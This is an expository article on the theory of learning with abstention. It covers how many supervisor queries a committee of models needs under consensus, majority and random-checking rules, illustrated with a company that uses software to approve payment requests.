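# Acting only when a committee of models agrees, and how many supervisor queries that takes

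## A committee of models that can ask a supervisor

In machine learning theory, learning with abstention covers systems that may decline to answer. Such a system receives inputs one at a time, and for each it either acts on its own prediction or passes the case to someone who knows the correct answer. Passing a case on takes up that person's time, but a wrong action can do much more harm. Researchers have worked out how many cases a system must pass on to keep its wrong actions under a fixed number, or to avoid them altogether.

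The simplest version starts from a committee, a finite set of candidate models that each answer every input. At least one model is always right, but nobody knows which. When all the models agree, their answer must be correct, since the right model gives it too. When they disagree, at least one is wrong, and the correct answer shows which ones.

The usual examples are tasks where errors have serious consequences. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, had card fraud in mind, where a human would look more closely at transactions on which the software abstains. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, compared the system to a general practitioner who refers a puzzling patient to a specialist. A wiki entry by jessicat (2016), *Reliable prediction*, describes a system in which 100 experts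 predict how a human would answer a question. If the experts that have done well so far agree closely, the system outputs their prediction; otherwise it asks the human.

### One round

Suppose a company lets software settle its payment requests. The committee consists of eight models, each in effect one reading of the company's payments policy. Each model takes a request and outputs "pay" or "refuse". The supervisor is the person or process that gives the correct answer when asked, here a finance officer who always applies the policy correctly. The number of models is k, here 8, and models that give the same output for every possible request count as one.

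A round goes like this:

1. A request arrives. It may come from an honest supplier, or from a fraudster who has studied the system and chosen the request to trip it up.
2. Each survivor answers. The survivors are the models that have contradicted no answer the supervisor has given so far. At the start all eight survive.
3. The system either acts on an answer, by paying or refusing, or it queries: it declines to act and asks the finance officer.
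4. If the officer's answer becomes known, the system removes every survivor that answered differently.

Suppose the first request is for £300, from a supplier the company has used for years. All eight models answer "pay" and the system pays. Next, the same supplier asks for £4,000 to go to a new bank account. Five models answer "pay" and three answer "refuse", so this is a disputed input, meaning that at least two of the remaining models give different answers. The system queries the officer, who answers "refuse", and the five models that answered "pay" drop out. The third request is for two payments of £6,000, and the policy requires a director's signature above £10,000. Two of the three remaining models answer "pay", the officer answers "refuse", and one model is left. The committee includes a model that is always right, so this must be it, and the system will never need to query the officer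 again.

The system in this story follows the consensus rule, which is to act when all survivors agree and query otherwise. Under the majority rule, it would always act on the answer most survivors give, and it would have paid out both the £4,000 and the £12,000. Both payments would have been mistakes, where a mistake means acting on a wrong answer without querying. Rejecting a legitimate invoice is also a mistake, and the basic theory counts it the same as paying a fraudulent one. A query is never a mistake, however many of the models were wrong. Other rules fall between these two, acting on some disputed inputs and querying on the rest, with a mistake budget m, the number of mistakes the rule may make over its whole run.

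Papers may call a query "abstaining" or "I don't know", or write it as ⊥, and may call the set of surviving models the "version space". More confusingly, several use k for the mistake budget and |H| for the size of the committee.

### The assumption that one model is right

Theorists call a situation realizable when at least one committee member answers every input correctly. Zhang and Chaudhuri define this formally as a property of the sequence of inputs and correct answers, so a model must make zero errors on that sequence but may be wrong on inputs outside it.

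The definition also requires the correct answer to be a fixed function of the input. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) assumed a single target function for the entire sequence of trials, and the later work on committees does the same. In the payment case, a "request" therefore has to include everything the right answer depends on. If the company pays an invoice on Monday, it should refuse to pay it again on Tuesday, so the input has to include the payment history. If the board rewrites the policy in June, a model that was right until May may be wrong afterwards, and the situation is no longer realizable unless the change was already built into some committee member.

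The supervisor must be right as well. One wrong answer from the finance officer removes the correct model for good.

### Free feedback and feedback on request

So far the system has learned the correct answer only by asking, which is called feedback on request. With free feedback, the system learns the correct answer after every round, whether or not it asked. For example, the finance officer might go through all the day's requests each evening and mark what the right decision would have been. This feedback is called free because the answers don't count as queries, though providing them still takes the officer's time.

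Papers differ on whether the learner may decline to answer and when it sees the correct answer. Littlestone's learner must always answer and is then told whether it was right, which for yes-or-no questions reveals the correct answer. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010), the learner may decline, and it sees the correct answer either way. In *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), the learner sees the correct answer only when it declines.

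Balsubramani noted that, under the consensus rule, it makes no difference whether the system learns the correct answer after acting. The system acts only when all the remaining models agree, and their shared answer is correct, so learning it afterwards would not eliminate any of them. Feedback can matter under a rule that allows mistakes. If the system pays a fraudulent invoice and no one reviews the payment, the models that recommended paying stay in the committee and can recommend paying the next one.

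In the reverse arrangement, the system learns the answer only if it acts, so there is no supervisor in the sense used above. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) covers this "censored" case alongside full feedback. A company that let doubtful requests lapse without a decision would be in roughly this position. It would learn about the payments it had made from complaints and chargebacks, but it would learn nothing about the requests it had dropped.

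### What a worst-case bound covers

In the realizable case, the consensus rule makes no mistakes and needs at most k − 1 queries for a committee of k models. The majority rule makes no queries and at most log₂ k mistakes, provided that it gets feedback without querying and each question has two possible answers. For the eight payment models, these bounds are seven queries for the consensus rule and three mistakes for the majority rule. For a committee of a thousand, they are 999 queries and nine mistakes.

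These worst-case bounds hold for every sequence of requests and don't depend on its length, so the cap is the same for a hundred requests as for ten million. Littlestone stressed that bounds of this kind need no assumption about which examples the learner sees or in what order, and that an adversary may choose both. In Balsubramani's description, the adversary also knows the whole past, including every answer the system has given.

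Most guarantees in statistical learning are weaker in this respect because they assume that inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. That assumption fails when a system's actions affect its later inputs. If the software pays a small invoice from an unknown firm, more such invoices are likely to follow. If it refuses a supplier, that supplier may rephrase the request or stop writing. A guarantee based on testing a model on last year's requests doesn't cover requests that result from the model's own decisions.

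A worst-case bound still holds in this setting because it covers every sequence of requests, including any that the fraudsters and suppliers produce in response to the system. The system's actions can affect which requests come next, but they must not change which answer is correct for a given input. The adversary can still leave the true function undecided while the system is answering. In one of Littlestone's proofs, it waits until after the last mistake, then picks any candidate still consistent with the answers given.

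However, the bound cannot be used to predict when queries will occur. Littlestone pointed out that a single input could repeat any number of times at the start, before the learner receives inputs it does not yet know how to respond to. The payment system might run for three years without a query, then make six in one morning when its first batch of foreign invoices arrives. A long period without queries is therefore poor evidence that the models would agree on inputs they have not yet seen.

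A cap on the number of mistakes also doesn't limit how bad each one is. A system that makes only three mistakes in ten million payments could still empty the account with the first. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observed that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees on regret (the shortfall against the best fixed policy) assume that all mistakes are recoverable, and essentially work by trying everything. They studied a learner that can make a limited number of queries to a mentor and for which some mistakes are irreparable. They showed that, in general, any algorithm either queries constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary online sense. For that case, they gave an algorithm whose regret and query rate both approach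 zero over time. A finite committee with one correct member is such a class, and the consensus rule achieves a stronger result for it, with no mistakes and a fixed limit on queries, but this relies on the strong assumption that one member is correct.

### Where the models come from

Counting a predictor's mistakes goes back to *On the prediction of general recursive functions* (Barzdiņš and Freivald, 1972), which studied how to predict the next value of an unknown function from the values so far. As Podnieks (1977) stated their result in *Computational complexity of prediction strategies*, for any numbered list of functions there is a strategy that predicts the n-th function on the list with at most log₂ n errors. Podnieks added that strategies this good need time of the order of 2^(2^(cm)), for some constant c, to compute the m-th prediction.

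Sixteen years later, Littlestone took up essentially the same model and credited Barzdiņš and Freivald for it. He called the majority rule the "halving algorithm" and traced the idea behind it to them, to Tom Mitchell's work on version spaces, and to Dana Angluin's work on learning from queries, where a learner proposes a complete rule and a teacher either accepts it or returns a counterexample. Littlestone was mainly interested in faster algorithms for particular classes of functions, but the framework lasted. It is now known as the mistake-bound model, in which the learner answers every time and one counts the errors.

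The subject also grew out of work on algorithms that refuse to guess. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) called a learning algorithm reliable if the program it produces answers "Yes" or "No" only when that answer is correct, and otherwise answers "I don't know". A program that always answers "I don't know" passes this test, so they also required the algorithm to be useful, meaning that with high probability the program declines on only a small fraction of inputs. They kept every candidate formula consistent with the examples and treated an answer as known when all the candidates agreed. This is already the consensus idea, and their running example, the tax definition of a dependant, resembles a payments policy. But their inputs came at random from a fixed distribution, with no adversary, and the finished program did not receive an answer to learn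 from when it said "I don't know".

Twenty years later, Li, Littman and Walsh introduced a model in which an adversary chooses the questions and the learner may decline to answer. They called it KWIK, for "knows what it knows". Except with a small probability δ, every answer the learner gives must be accurate to within a tolerance ε, and the number of times it declines must stay under a fixed bound. Neither ε nor δ is needed for yes-or-no questions with noise-free answers. The paper's "enumeration algorithm" is the consensus rule. A longer journal version followed in 2011.

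Li and colleagues designed KWIK for exploration in reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions determine what data it learns from. In one of their examples, an agent travels repeatedly through a small network and must find the lowest-cost of three paths. The cost of each link depends on unknown weights. The agent first takes the middle path, which costs 13. An ordinary regression can fit those observations with weights that put the other two paths at 14, and an agent that relies on this fit will take the middle path forever, although the top path costs only 12. A KWIK learner identifies which costs the data determine. The data leave the costs of two links on the top path undetermined, so the learner provisionally treats them as zero, tries the path and finds that it costs less. KWIK was meant for environments that react to the learner, which is why Li and colleagues adopted the adversarial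 inputs of the mistake-bound model.

The mistake-bound model and KWIK are the extremes of a single scale. Sayedi and colleagues pointed out that a learner with no queries is in the mistake-bound model and a learner with no mistakes is in KWIK. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) likewise places learners with a bounded number of mistakes between the two. Any KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner with the same bound if it guesses wherever it would have asked. The reverse conversion can't always keep the same bound, because Li and colleagues gave a class of functions that is exponentially harder to learn without mistakes than with them.

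## Running the consensus rule and counting its queries

The consensus rule only has to keep a list of the surviving models. It runs as follows:

1. Put all k models on the list.
2. When an input arrives, run every survivor on it and compare the answers.
3. If all the answers are the same, act on that answer and wait for the next input.
4. If at least two answers differ, query the supervisor. Do what the supervisor answers, and strike off every survivor that answered differently.
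5. If this leaves no survivor, stop acting. No committee member was right on every input, so the supervisor decides every case until someone supplies a new committee.
6. Otherwise, return to step 2.

With yes-or-no questions and feedback on request, the list can never become empty, because the payment system queries only when some surviving models answer "pay" and others "refuse", and the officer's answer must match one side. If all eight models are bad, the list could therefore shrink to one bad model, and the system would then act on that model's answers without ever querying again.

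Step 5 matters when a question has three or more possible answers, such as "pay", "refuse" and "pay half", because the officer may choose one that no survivor gave. It also matters with free feedback. The system should then repeat the check after acting, because the officer's evening review may show that all the survivors agreed on a wrong answer, though by then the mistake has happened. An empty list proves that no member was always right, but a model can remain on the list without always having been right.

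Each round takes up to k model runs, but the system can stop once two answers differ. Balsubramani considered the list of candidates the rule's major drawback, since storing them all can take exponential memory. In some special cases, a program can track the remaining candidates without listing them.

### Why it makes no mistakes and at most k − 1 queries

Suppose model C is right on every input. The supervisor is also right, so C always stays on the list. Whenever the surviving models agree, they agree with C, so the system makes no mistakes.

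The system queries the supervisor only when two remaining models disagree. At least one of them must be wrong, so every query removes at least one model. Only the k − 1 models other than C can be removed, so the system makes at most k − 1 queries.

This argument works for any number of possible answers and any order of inputs. The limit on queries doesn't depend on C, because each query requires at least two surviving models and removes at least one, so at most one model can remain after k − 1 queries. Li and colleagues required the query limit for any KWIK learner to hold even if no candidate is right, although the learner's answers may then be wrong. This count excludes the cases that the supervisor takes over in step 5.

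Several models may be right on every input that arrives, even if they differ on inputs that never come up. If g models make no error on the sequence, they all stay on the list, and the limit falls to k − g. Suppose three of the eight payment models are right on all domestic requests and differ only on foreign invoices. As long as no foreign invoice arrives, the system makes at most five queries instead of seven. The company can't know g in advance, though, so it should still plan for seven.

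### An example with five models

In the realizable case, where one model is always correct, the system queries in exactly the rounds when some model makes its first error. At the start of each round, the survivors are the models that have made no errors. If any of them errs, it disagrees with the always-correct model and the system queries. Otherwise they all agree and the system acts. When several models make their first error on the same input, a single query removes them all.

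Take five models, A to E, of which C is always right. The table shows three sequences of inputs.

| How the errors fall | Models that err on each input | Survivors after each query | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | A; then B; then D; then E | B, C, D, E; then C, D, E; then C, E; then C | 4 |
| In pairs | A and B; then D and E | C, D, E; then C | 2 |
| All at once | A, B, D and E | C | 1 |

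The first sequence reaches the limit of k − 1 queries. In the last sequence, four of the five models are wrong on the same input, and a system that followed the majority would have acted on their answer. The consensus rule needs the fewest queries in this case, since one query removes all four. Shared errors reduce the number of queries as long as at least one model doesn't share them. If C had also been wrong in the same way, the system would have acted on the wrong answer without querying. The realizability assumption rules this out.

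The order of the inputs also matters. Suppose the same committee receives all seven inputs from the table. If the four single-error inputs come first, the system makes four queries, then none on the other three inputs. If the input on which four models err comes first, the system makes only one query. If the input on which only A errs comes first, followed by the two paired inputs, it makes three. The full committee disagrees on all seven inputs, so counting its disagreements on old data can greatly overstate the number of queries.

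### When the count reaches k − 1

The number of queries reaches k − 1 only if each query removes exactly one model. Sayedi and colleagues gave a condition under which this can happen for yes-or-no questions. For every group of two or more committee members, there must be an input on which exactly one member disagrees with all the others.

They omitted the proof, which is short. The adversary begins with the full committee and presents an input on which one model disagrees with all the others. The system queries the supervisor, and the correct answer is the one that all the others gave, so only the dissenting model is removed. There is again an input on which one of the remaining models disagrees with the rest, and the adversary repeats the step until one model is left, which takes k − 1 queries. The last model has agreed with every correct answer, so the sequence is realizable.

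The condition is also necessary. If some sequence produces k − 1 queries, the models leave one by one. In any group of two or more models, the first member to leave does so by itself, so it must have disagreed with all the other survivors, including the rest of the group. The input at the query that removes it is therefore one on which a single member of the group stands alone.

A committee of four models fails the condition if the models differ on only two inputs and answer them yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no. Each input splits the models two against two, so the system needs at most two queries, not k − 1 = 3. For other committees, the maximum is much further below k − 1.

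**Singletons.** In a committee of singletons, each model answers "yes" to a single, different input. Suppose a company learns that a fraudster has taken over exactly one of its 1,000 supplier accounts, but doesn't know which. Each of 1,000 models flags a different supplier. When a supplier sends its first request, one model disagrees with all the others, so the system queries the officer. If the officer finds the account genuine, the system removes only the model that flagged it. In the worst case, the officer clears 999 suppliers before the system can identify the last account as the stolen one. The average is about 500 queries if every account is equally likely to be the stolen one and all the suppliers eventually write in.

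Sayedi and colleagues used the same construction with strings of n binary digits, which gives 2ⁿ models and up to 2ⁿ − 1 queries. For 20 digits, that is up to 1,048,575 queries. A learner that always answers "no" until it is wrong makes only one mistake with this committee. In the payment case, the company pays the fraudster once, provided it discovers the mistake. Whether this is better than 999 queries depends on the size of the payment.

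**Thresholds.** Suppose eight models each pay any request up to a limit, and the limits are £1,000, £2,000 and so on up to £8,000. Requests then arrive for £1,500, £2,500 and so on up to £7,500, and the officer approves them all. Each approval rules out only the model with the lowest remaining limit, so the system makes seven queries. Zhang and Chaudhuri proved that, for any set of n thresholds, an optimal learner that may make no mistakes needs exactly n − 1 queries in the worst case.

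The consensus rule has to take requests as they come and can query only about the current one. If the officer were willing to answer hypothetical questions, the system could start in the middle, at £4,500, and find the right limit in three. This wouldn't help with the singletons, where each question about a supplier may rule out only one model. Choosing which questions to ask is the subject of active learning, and Balsubramani noted that researchers in that field independently arrived at the same elimination procedure.

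A fraudster who wanted to waste the officer's time could send these sequences of requests, and the usual count includes every query they cause. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* instead penalizes the learner for declining ordinary inputs but not for declining an adversary's.

### Why no error-free rule makes fewer queries

No rule can skip any of these queries without risking a mistake. Suppose two survivors, X and Y, give different answers to an input. Both have agreed with every correct answer so far, so either could be the always-correct model. Acting on X's answer would be a mistake if Y is right, and acting on Y's would be a mistake if X is right. Any other answer would be wrong in both cases.

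The same reasoning applies to every disputed input. The consensus rule's survivors are exactly the models that have made no error so far, so the set of survivors depends only on the inputs and their correct answers. Another rule might receive more of those answers, for example through free feedback, but they still wouldn't distinguish X from Y. So on any sequence, a rule that guarantees no mistakes must query whenever the consensus rule does.

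A system that pays every request makes no queries, and in a month without fraud or error it also makes no mistakes. But it doesn't guarantee that it will avoid mistakes, because it would have made one if a different committee member had been the correct one.

No deterministic rule has a better worst case than Zhang and Chaudhuri's more general algorithm, whatever the mistake budget. With a budget of zero, the algorithm queries on every disputed input and so becomes the consensus rule. The test for disagreement in their pseudocode is reversed, though the comments beside it are correct.

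KWIK also allows a small probability δ of failure, so the system could save some queries by discarding a random fraction δ of its models before starting. With 1,000 models and δ set at 1%, it would discard ten and make at most 989 queries instead of 999, a saving of only about 1%. The guarantee would fail if the correct model were among the ten, which has a probability of 1% provided that nobody chose the correct model after seeing which ones the system had discarded.

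### Choosing a smaller committee

If a system must make no mistakes, the remaining way to save queries is to start with a better committee. Li and colleagues illustrated this with a bar that has n regular patrons. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner knows there is one of each but not who they are, and wants to predict whether a fight will break out when a given group is present. A query here means declining to predict and waiting to see what happens.

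The owner could memorise the outcome for each of the 2ⁿ possible groups, which takes up to 2ⁿ queries. Or the owner could use a committee with one model for each way of choosing one patron as the instigator and another as the peacemaker. There are n(n − 1) such models, so the consensus rule needs at most n(n − 1) − 1 queries. (The 2008 paper gives n(n − 1), which is one more than necessary.) For ten patrons, the maximum is 89 queries with the consensus rule and 1,024 with memorisation. For twenty, it is 379 and 1,048,576.

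The consensus rule needs fewer queries than memorising because it assumes exactly one instigator and one peacemaker. If two patrons start fights, no model in the committee is always right. Memorising would still work, because it assumes only that the same group always behaves the same way.

Even 89 is too high for ten patrons, because this committee doesn't meet the condition for reaching k − 1. A model predicts a fight only if its instigator is in the group and its peacemaker is not, so for a group of s patrons, s(10 − s) of the 90 models predict a fight. If the bar is empty or everyone is there, no model predicts a fight and the owner needs no query. For any other group, between 9 and 25 models predict a fight and the rest predict none. The first query therefore removes at least nine models and leaves at most 81, which allows at most 80 more queries, for a total of at most 81. For n patrons,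 the same argument gives a limit of (n − 1)².

jessicat noted that it is hard to prove KWIK guarantees for anything more complicated than a small finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors. A finite committee always has the k − 1 limit, but this is little help when k runs into the billions, as it does for singletons on strings of 31 digits.

### Members that can decline to answer

So far every model has answered every input, but a payment model built from domestic invoices might decline to answer on foreign ones. Li and colleagues' union algorithm handles this case. Each committee member is itself a KWIK learner, which may decline a limited number of times while it learns. The system queries the supervisor if any member declines or if two members give different answers. It then gives the correct answer to the members that declined, for them to learn from, and removes those that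 answered wrongly.

If member i declines at most Bᵢ times, the system makes at most B₁ + … + Bₖ + (k − 1) queries. The first part covers queries caused by a member declining, and the k − 1 covers those caused by disagreement. When no member ever declines, every Bᵢ is zero and the limit is k − 1 again. (The formula in the 2008 paper has 1 − k in place of k − 1, but the proof beneath it supports k − 1.)

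In the paper's example, a committee of two members predicts one number from another. One member assumes the output is the distance between the input and an unknown point, and the other assumes the output lies on a straight line. Each declines to predict at most twice, so the limit is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 queries. Both decline on the first two inputs, 2 and 8, and the supervisor gives the correct outputs, 2 and 4. These answers fix the distance model's unknown point at 4, and the line model's slope at 1/3 and intercept at 4/3. For the third input, 1, the distance model predicts 3 and the line model predicts 5/3. They disagree, so the system queries the supervisor again. The correct output is 3, and the line model is removed. The run takes three queries instead of five because both members learned from each of the first two answers.

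## Majority voting and the feedback it needs

The majority rule makes no queries, but its limit on mistakes holds only if the system finds out whenever it has acted wrongly. The rule runs as follows:

1. Put all k models on the list.
2. When an input arrives, run every survivor on it and act on the answer that most of them give. In a tie, act on either answer.
3. When the correct answer arrives, strike off every survivor that answered differently.

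Suppose for now that each question has two possible answers and that the system gets feedback on every answer. If the system makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining models gave the wrong answer, and step 3 removes them all. After M mistakes, at most k/2ᴹ models remain. The model that is always right is one of them, so k/2ᴹ is at least 1, and M is at most log₂ k.

If g models are always right, at least g models remain after M mistakes, so k/2ᴹ is at least g and the limit falls to log₂(k/g). Three of the eight payment models are right on all domestic requests. As long as only domestic requests arrive, the limit is log₂(8/3), or about 1.4, so the system makes at most one mistake. Under the consensus rule, it would make up to five queries. Doubling a committee of k models raises the limit by one mistake under the majority rule and by k queries under the consensus rule.

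Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023) pointed out in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* that the majority rule does worst when the minority is always right and almost as large as the majority. The eight models with payment limits from £1,000 to £8,000 can produce this case. A request for £4,500 splits them four against four. If the system pays and the correct answer is "refuse", four models remain, and a request for £2,500 splits those two against two. A third request, for £1,500, can cause a third mistake.

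For some committees, a learner can guarantee fewer than log₂ k mistakes. Zhang and Chaudhuri explain that the best mistake guarantee for a deterministic learner that must always act is the committee's Littlestone dimension. This is the largest d for which an adversary can plan d rounds of inputs, each depending on the previous correct answers, so that every possible sequence of correct answers fits some committee member. There are 2ᵈ such sequences and each needs a different member, so d is at most log₂ k. Littlestone's optimal algorithm follows the side whose models have the higher Littlestone dimension, even if that side has fewer models.

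### More than two possible answers

Suppose the finance officer can also answer "pay half". Ten models answer a request, four with "pay", three with "refuse" and three with "pay half". No answer has a majority, so the system acts on the most common one and pays. If the correct answer was "refuse", only three of the ten models remain.

The limit of log₂ k still holds for any number of possible answers. After a mistake, only the models that gave the correct answer survive. This group is no larger than the group the system followed, and no model is in both, so at most half of the committee survives.

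This argument works only if the system learns the correct answer. If it learns only that it was wrong, it can remove the models it followed, but it can't tell which of the others were right. With r possible answers, the largest group contains at least 1/r of the remaining models, so each mistake is guaranteed to remove only that fraction, and the limit on mistakes rises to at most r ln k. For three possible answers, counting whole models gives a limit of four mistakes instead of three for a committee of eight, and 15 instead of nine for a committee of a thousand. With two possible answers, the limit stays the same, because learning that one answer is wrong identifies the other as correct.

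The loss can be much larger when there are many possible answers. *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps* (Geneson, Li and Tang, 2025) gives the example of guessing a user's passcode from footage of their movements, where a failed login doesn't reveal the correct code. If a committee has one model for each four-digit code, a system that learns the correct code after its first mistake makes no more, but one that learns only that the login failed may make 9,999 mistakes. The paper also cites a general result by Long that, for large r, receiving only "right" or "wrong" multiplies the best achievable number of mistakes by at most about r ln r.

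### When the system must ask

The majority rule never queries, so it learns nothing when feedback comes only on request. The system could instead query occasionally and act on the majority's answer the rest of the time. But if the length of the run is unlimited, allowing the system m mistakes over the whole run saves no queries in the worst case.

The singleton committee, whose 1,000 models each flag a different supplier account as the stolen one, shows why. Suppose the system is deterministic, so its actions depend only on the requests and the officer's answers. The adversary sends request after request from the first supplier until the system queries. If the system pays more than m of them, it exceeds its allowance if this account is the stolen one, and if it refuses more than m, it exceeds its allowance if another account is. Until it queries, it has no information that could tell these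 cases apart, so it must query by the (2m + 1)th request.

The officer then answers that the account is genuine, which removes one model, and the adversary moves on to the next supplier. By the time one model is left, the system has made 999 queries. For m = 9, the whole attack takes at most 19 × 999 = 18,981 requests. With free feedback, the same committee makes one mistake and no queries.

*Some Label Efficient Learning Results* (Helmbold and Panizza, 1997) uses an adversary of this kind, which repeats an input on which exactly one model disagrees with the rest until the learner queries the supervisor. The argument also covers learners that decide at random whether to query. If such a learner's expected number of mistakes stays bounded however long the run lasts, the adversary can still force k − 1 queries.

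The same approach works for any committee. Suppose the inputs follow the sequence that requires the most queries under the consensus rule, except that each disputed input repeats until the learner asks. Any action on a disputed input would be wrong according to at least one surviving model, so a learner with a fixed limit on mistakes must eventually ask. The officer's answer then removes the same models as it would under the consensus rule. So when feedback comes only on request and the number of rounds is unlimited, allowing mistakes does not reduce the number of queries in the worst case. The majority rule avoids queries only because it gets feedback without asking.

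If the officer provides that feedback by reviewing every request in the evening, ten million requests need ten million reviews. The officer could skip the requests on which all survivors agreed, since the action on those was right. That leaves at most k − 1 reviews, the same as the consensus rule's limit on queries, but the company also makes up to log₂ k mistakes. Helmbold and Panizza found that an adversary can force e errors and k + e − 2ᵉ reviews in the same run. With a thousand models and five errors, that is 973 reviews. Checking disputed requests afterwards benefits the company only by letting it act on them immediately.

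### Where mistakes come to light

The proof of the log₂ k limit uses feedback only after a mistake, so the system only needs to learn of each mistake, along with the correct answer if there are more than two possible answers. Forecasting meets this condition without a supervisor. Geneson and colleagues mention forecasts of weather, electricity load and financial prices, where the learner sees the true outcome whatever it predicted.

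In other applications, getting the correct answer takes extra work. Helmbold and Panizza had text classification and speech recognition in mind, where a computer can collect millions of documents or recordings but a person has to label each one. In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021), Gangrade, Kag and colleagues considered a small device that can send hard cases to a more accurate model on a server, and a medical system that can recommend further tests instead of giving a diagnosis. If the device classifies an input itself, or the medical system gives a diagnosis without further tests, there is no reliable answer to check the result against.

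Delayed feedback also weakens the guarantee. Suppose the payment system handles 200 requests a day and feedback arrives only in the evening. A fraudster who finds a request that the majority gets wrong can send 200 like it before the system removes any models. The system still removes at least half of the remaining models after each day with a mistake, so a committee of eight has at most three such days, with up to 600 mistakes in total.

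Often a learner discovers only one kind of mistake, as with the company that hears about its wrong payments but not about the honest requests it dropped. Theorists call this apple tasting, after a model by Helmbold, Littlestone and Long in which the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by eating it. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter, whose users notice spam in their inbox but usually don't see genuine messages moved to the spam folder.

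The majority rule can fail badly under these conditions. Suppose each of 1,000 models would pay only one supplier, and each would pay a different one. The majority refuses every request and the system gets no feedback, so it refuses the one genuine supplier forever.

The system could instead pay whenever at least one survivor would pay. It would then never refuse a payment it should have made, and every wrong payment would remove at least one model, so it would make at most k − 1 mistakes. This is the consensus rule with a risky payment in place of the query. Li and colleagues made a similar point when they compared KWIK with apple tasting, where the learner asks for information by predicting a particular outcome.

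For a large committee and a limited number of requests, Chase and Mehalel found a better rule. For each model, the system counts how often it refused when the model answered "pay". A model's weight starts at 1 and grows exponentially with this count, and the system pays when the survivors in favour have a combined weight of at least k. A large group can therefore trigger a payment early on, but a lone model can do so only after the system has overruled it many times. With the right growth rate, the number of mistakes over T requests is at most of the order of √(T log k). For a million models and a million requests, the proven limit is about 31,000 mistakes, compared with 999,999 for paying whenever any survivor would pay and 19 for the majority rule with full feedback.

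Work on apple tasting often aims for a weaker guarantee than a fixed cap on mistakes. *Apple Tasting* (2023) counts a class of models as learnable if the number of mistakes grows more slowly than the number of rounds. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) uses the same criterion and lets the learner choose the order of the inputs.

### Checking at random

If the number of rounds is limited, a system that gets feedback only when it queries the supervisor can make fewer queries by checking disputed inputs at random. Helmbold and Panizza called this label-efficient prediction. The closely related term "selective sampling" also covers methods for inputs drawn from a fixed distribution. In the simplest version of label-efficient prediction, the system queries each disputed input with probability p and otherwise acts on the majority's answer.

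Over T rounds, the expected number of queries is at most pT. Whenever the majority is wrong, the system queries with probability p, and the query removes at least half of the remaining models. On average, the system makes at most 1/p − 1 mistakes before each such query, and the committee can halve at most log₂ k times. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most (1/p − 1) log₂ k.

For a million models, 10,000 rounds and p = 10%, this gives at most 1,000 queries and about 179 mistakes on average. The consensus rule would make no mistakes but might query in all 10,000 rounds. With only eight models, random checking would make little sense, since the consensus rule needs at most seven queries.

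The adversary must not be able to predict which disputed inputs the system will query. If the system queried every tenth one, the adversary could make the majority wrong on the other nine and right on the tenth.

No choice of p makes both numbers small. Helmbold and Panizza proved that an adversary can force at least 2T/(9L) expected mistakes on a learner that follows the majority when it doesn't ask and makes at most L queries on average, provided L is at most k/3. The adversary divides the run into 3L blocks, each with a different lone dissenter, and picks one of the dissenters at random to be the model that is always right. The learner has at most a one-in-three chance of querying during that model's block. If it doesn't, it is wrong on all T/(3L) rounds of the block. With 10,000 rounds and 1,000 queries, the minimum is about two mistakes, far below the 179 above, though it doubles whenever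 the number of queries halves.

The system can use its queries better by checking even splits more often than lopsided ones. Castro and colleagues studied the case where the system acts first and asks afterwards, so that an error counts even when the system checks it. They worked out that it should check with probability 1/log₂(1/s), where s is the minority's share of the surviving models. It then checks an even split every time, a split of one quarter to three quarters half the time, and a lone dissenter among 1,024 models one time in ten.

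With these probabilities, the expected number of errors is at most log₂ k, the same limit as with full feedback. At any point, log₂ of the number of survivors bounds the expected number of errors still to come. When the majority is wrong and the system checks, only the fraction s survives, which lowers this bound by log₂(1/s). The system checks with probability 1/log₂(1/s), so each error lowers the bound by exactly one on average. This doesn't conflict with the k − 1 result, because the checks can still add up to k − 1 over a long enough run.

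These guarantees hold only on average. With p = 10%, a fraudster who sends the same kind of invoice 20 times has a 12% chance of being paid every time. Chase and Mehalel prefer deterministic learners, partly because their limits always hold and partly because an adversary may find out how the system generates its random numbers. The average number of mistakes is also the wrong measure if a single mistake could be disastrous. Plaut and colleagues instead multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so many safe rounds can't offset one very dangerous one.

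A fixed quota of queries is also riskier than a limit on the average number. Helmbold and Panizza computed the best strategy for a learner that can never exceed its quota. With 1,000 models and a quota of eight, the adversary can split the remaining models almost evenly at each query, leaving at least two when the queries run out. The learner can then do no better than guess at random, so on average it is wrong in half of the remaining rounds.

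Gangrade and colleagues applied random checking to committees whose members may themselves decline to answer. Among the members that make no mistakes, they took the one that declines least often as their benchmark. That member may keep declining as long as hard cases arrive, so queries have no fixed cap, and they counted only the system's queries beyond that member's. Over T rounds, for any μ between 0 and 1, their method makes on the order of T^μ mistakes and T^(1−μ) extra queries, ignoring logarithmic factors and committee size. They proved that no method can improve on this dependence on T. For a million rounds and μ = ½, both are on the order of a thousand. Against an adversary, however, their limit on mistakes grows in proportion to committee size, or slightly faster, and they left open whether it has to.

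## Choosing how many mistakes to allow

The consensus rule makes no mistakes, and the majority rule makes no queries. A company that can tolerate one or two wrong payments may want a system that makes at most m mistakes and as few queries as possible. From here on, we assume that each question has two possible answers and that feedback is free, meaning the system learns the correct answer after every round. If feedback came only on request, allowing m mistakes would save no queries in the worst case.

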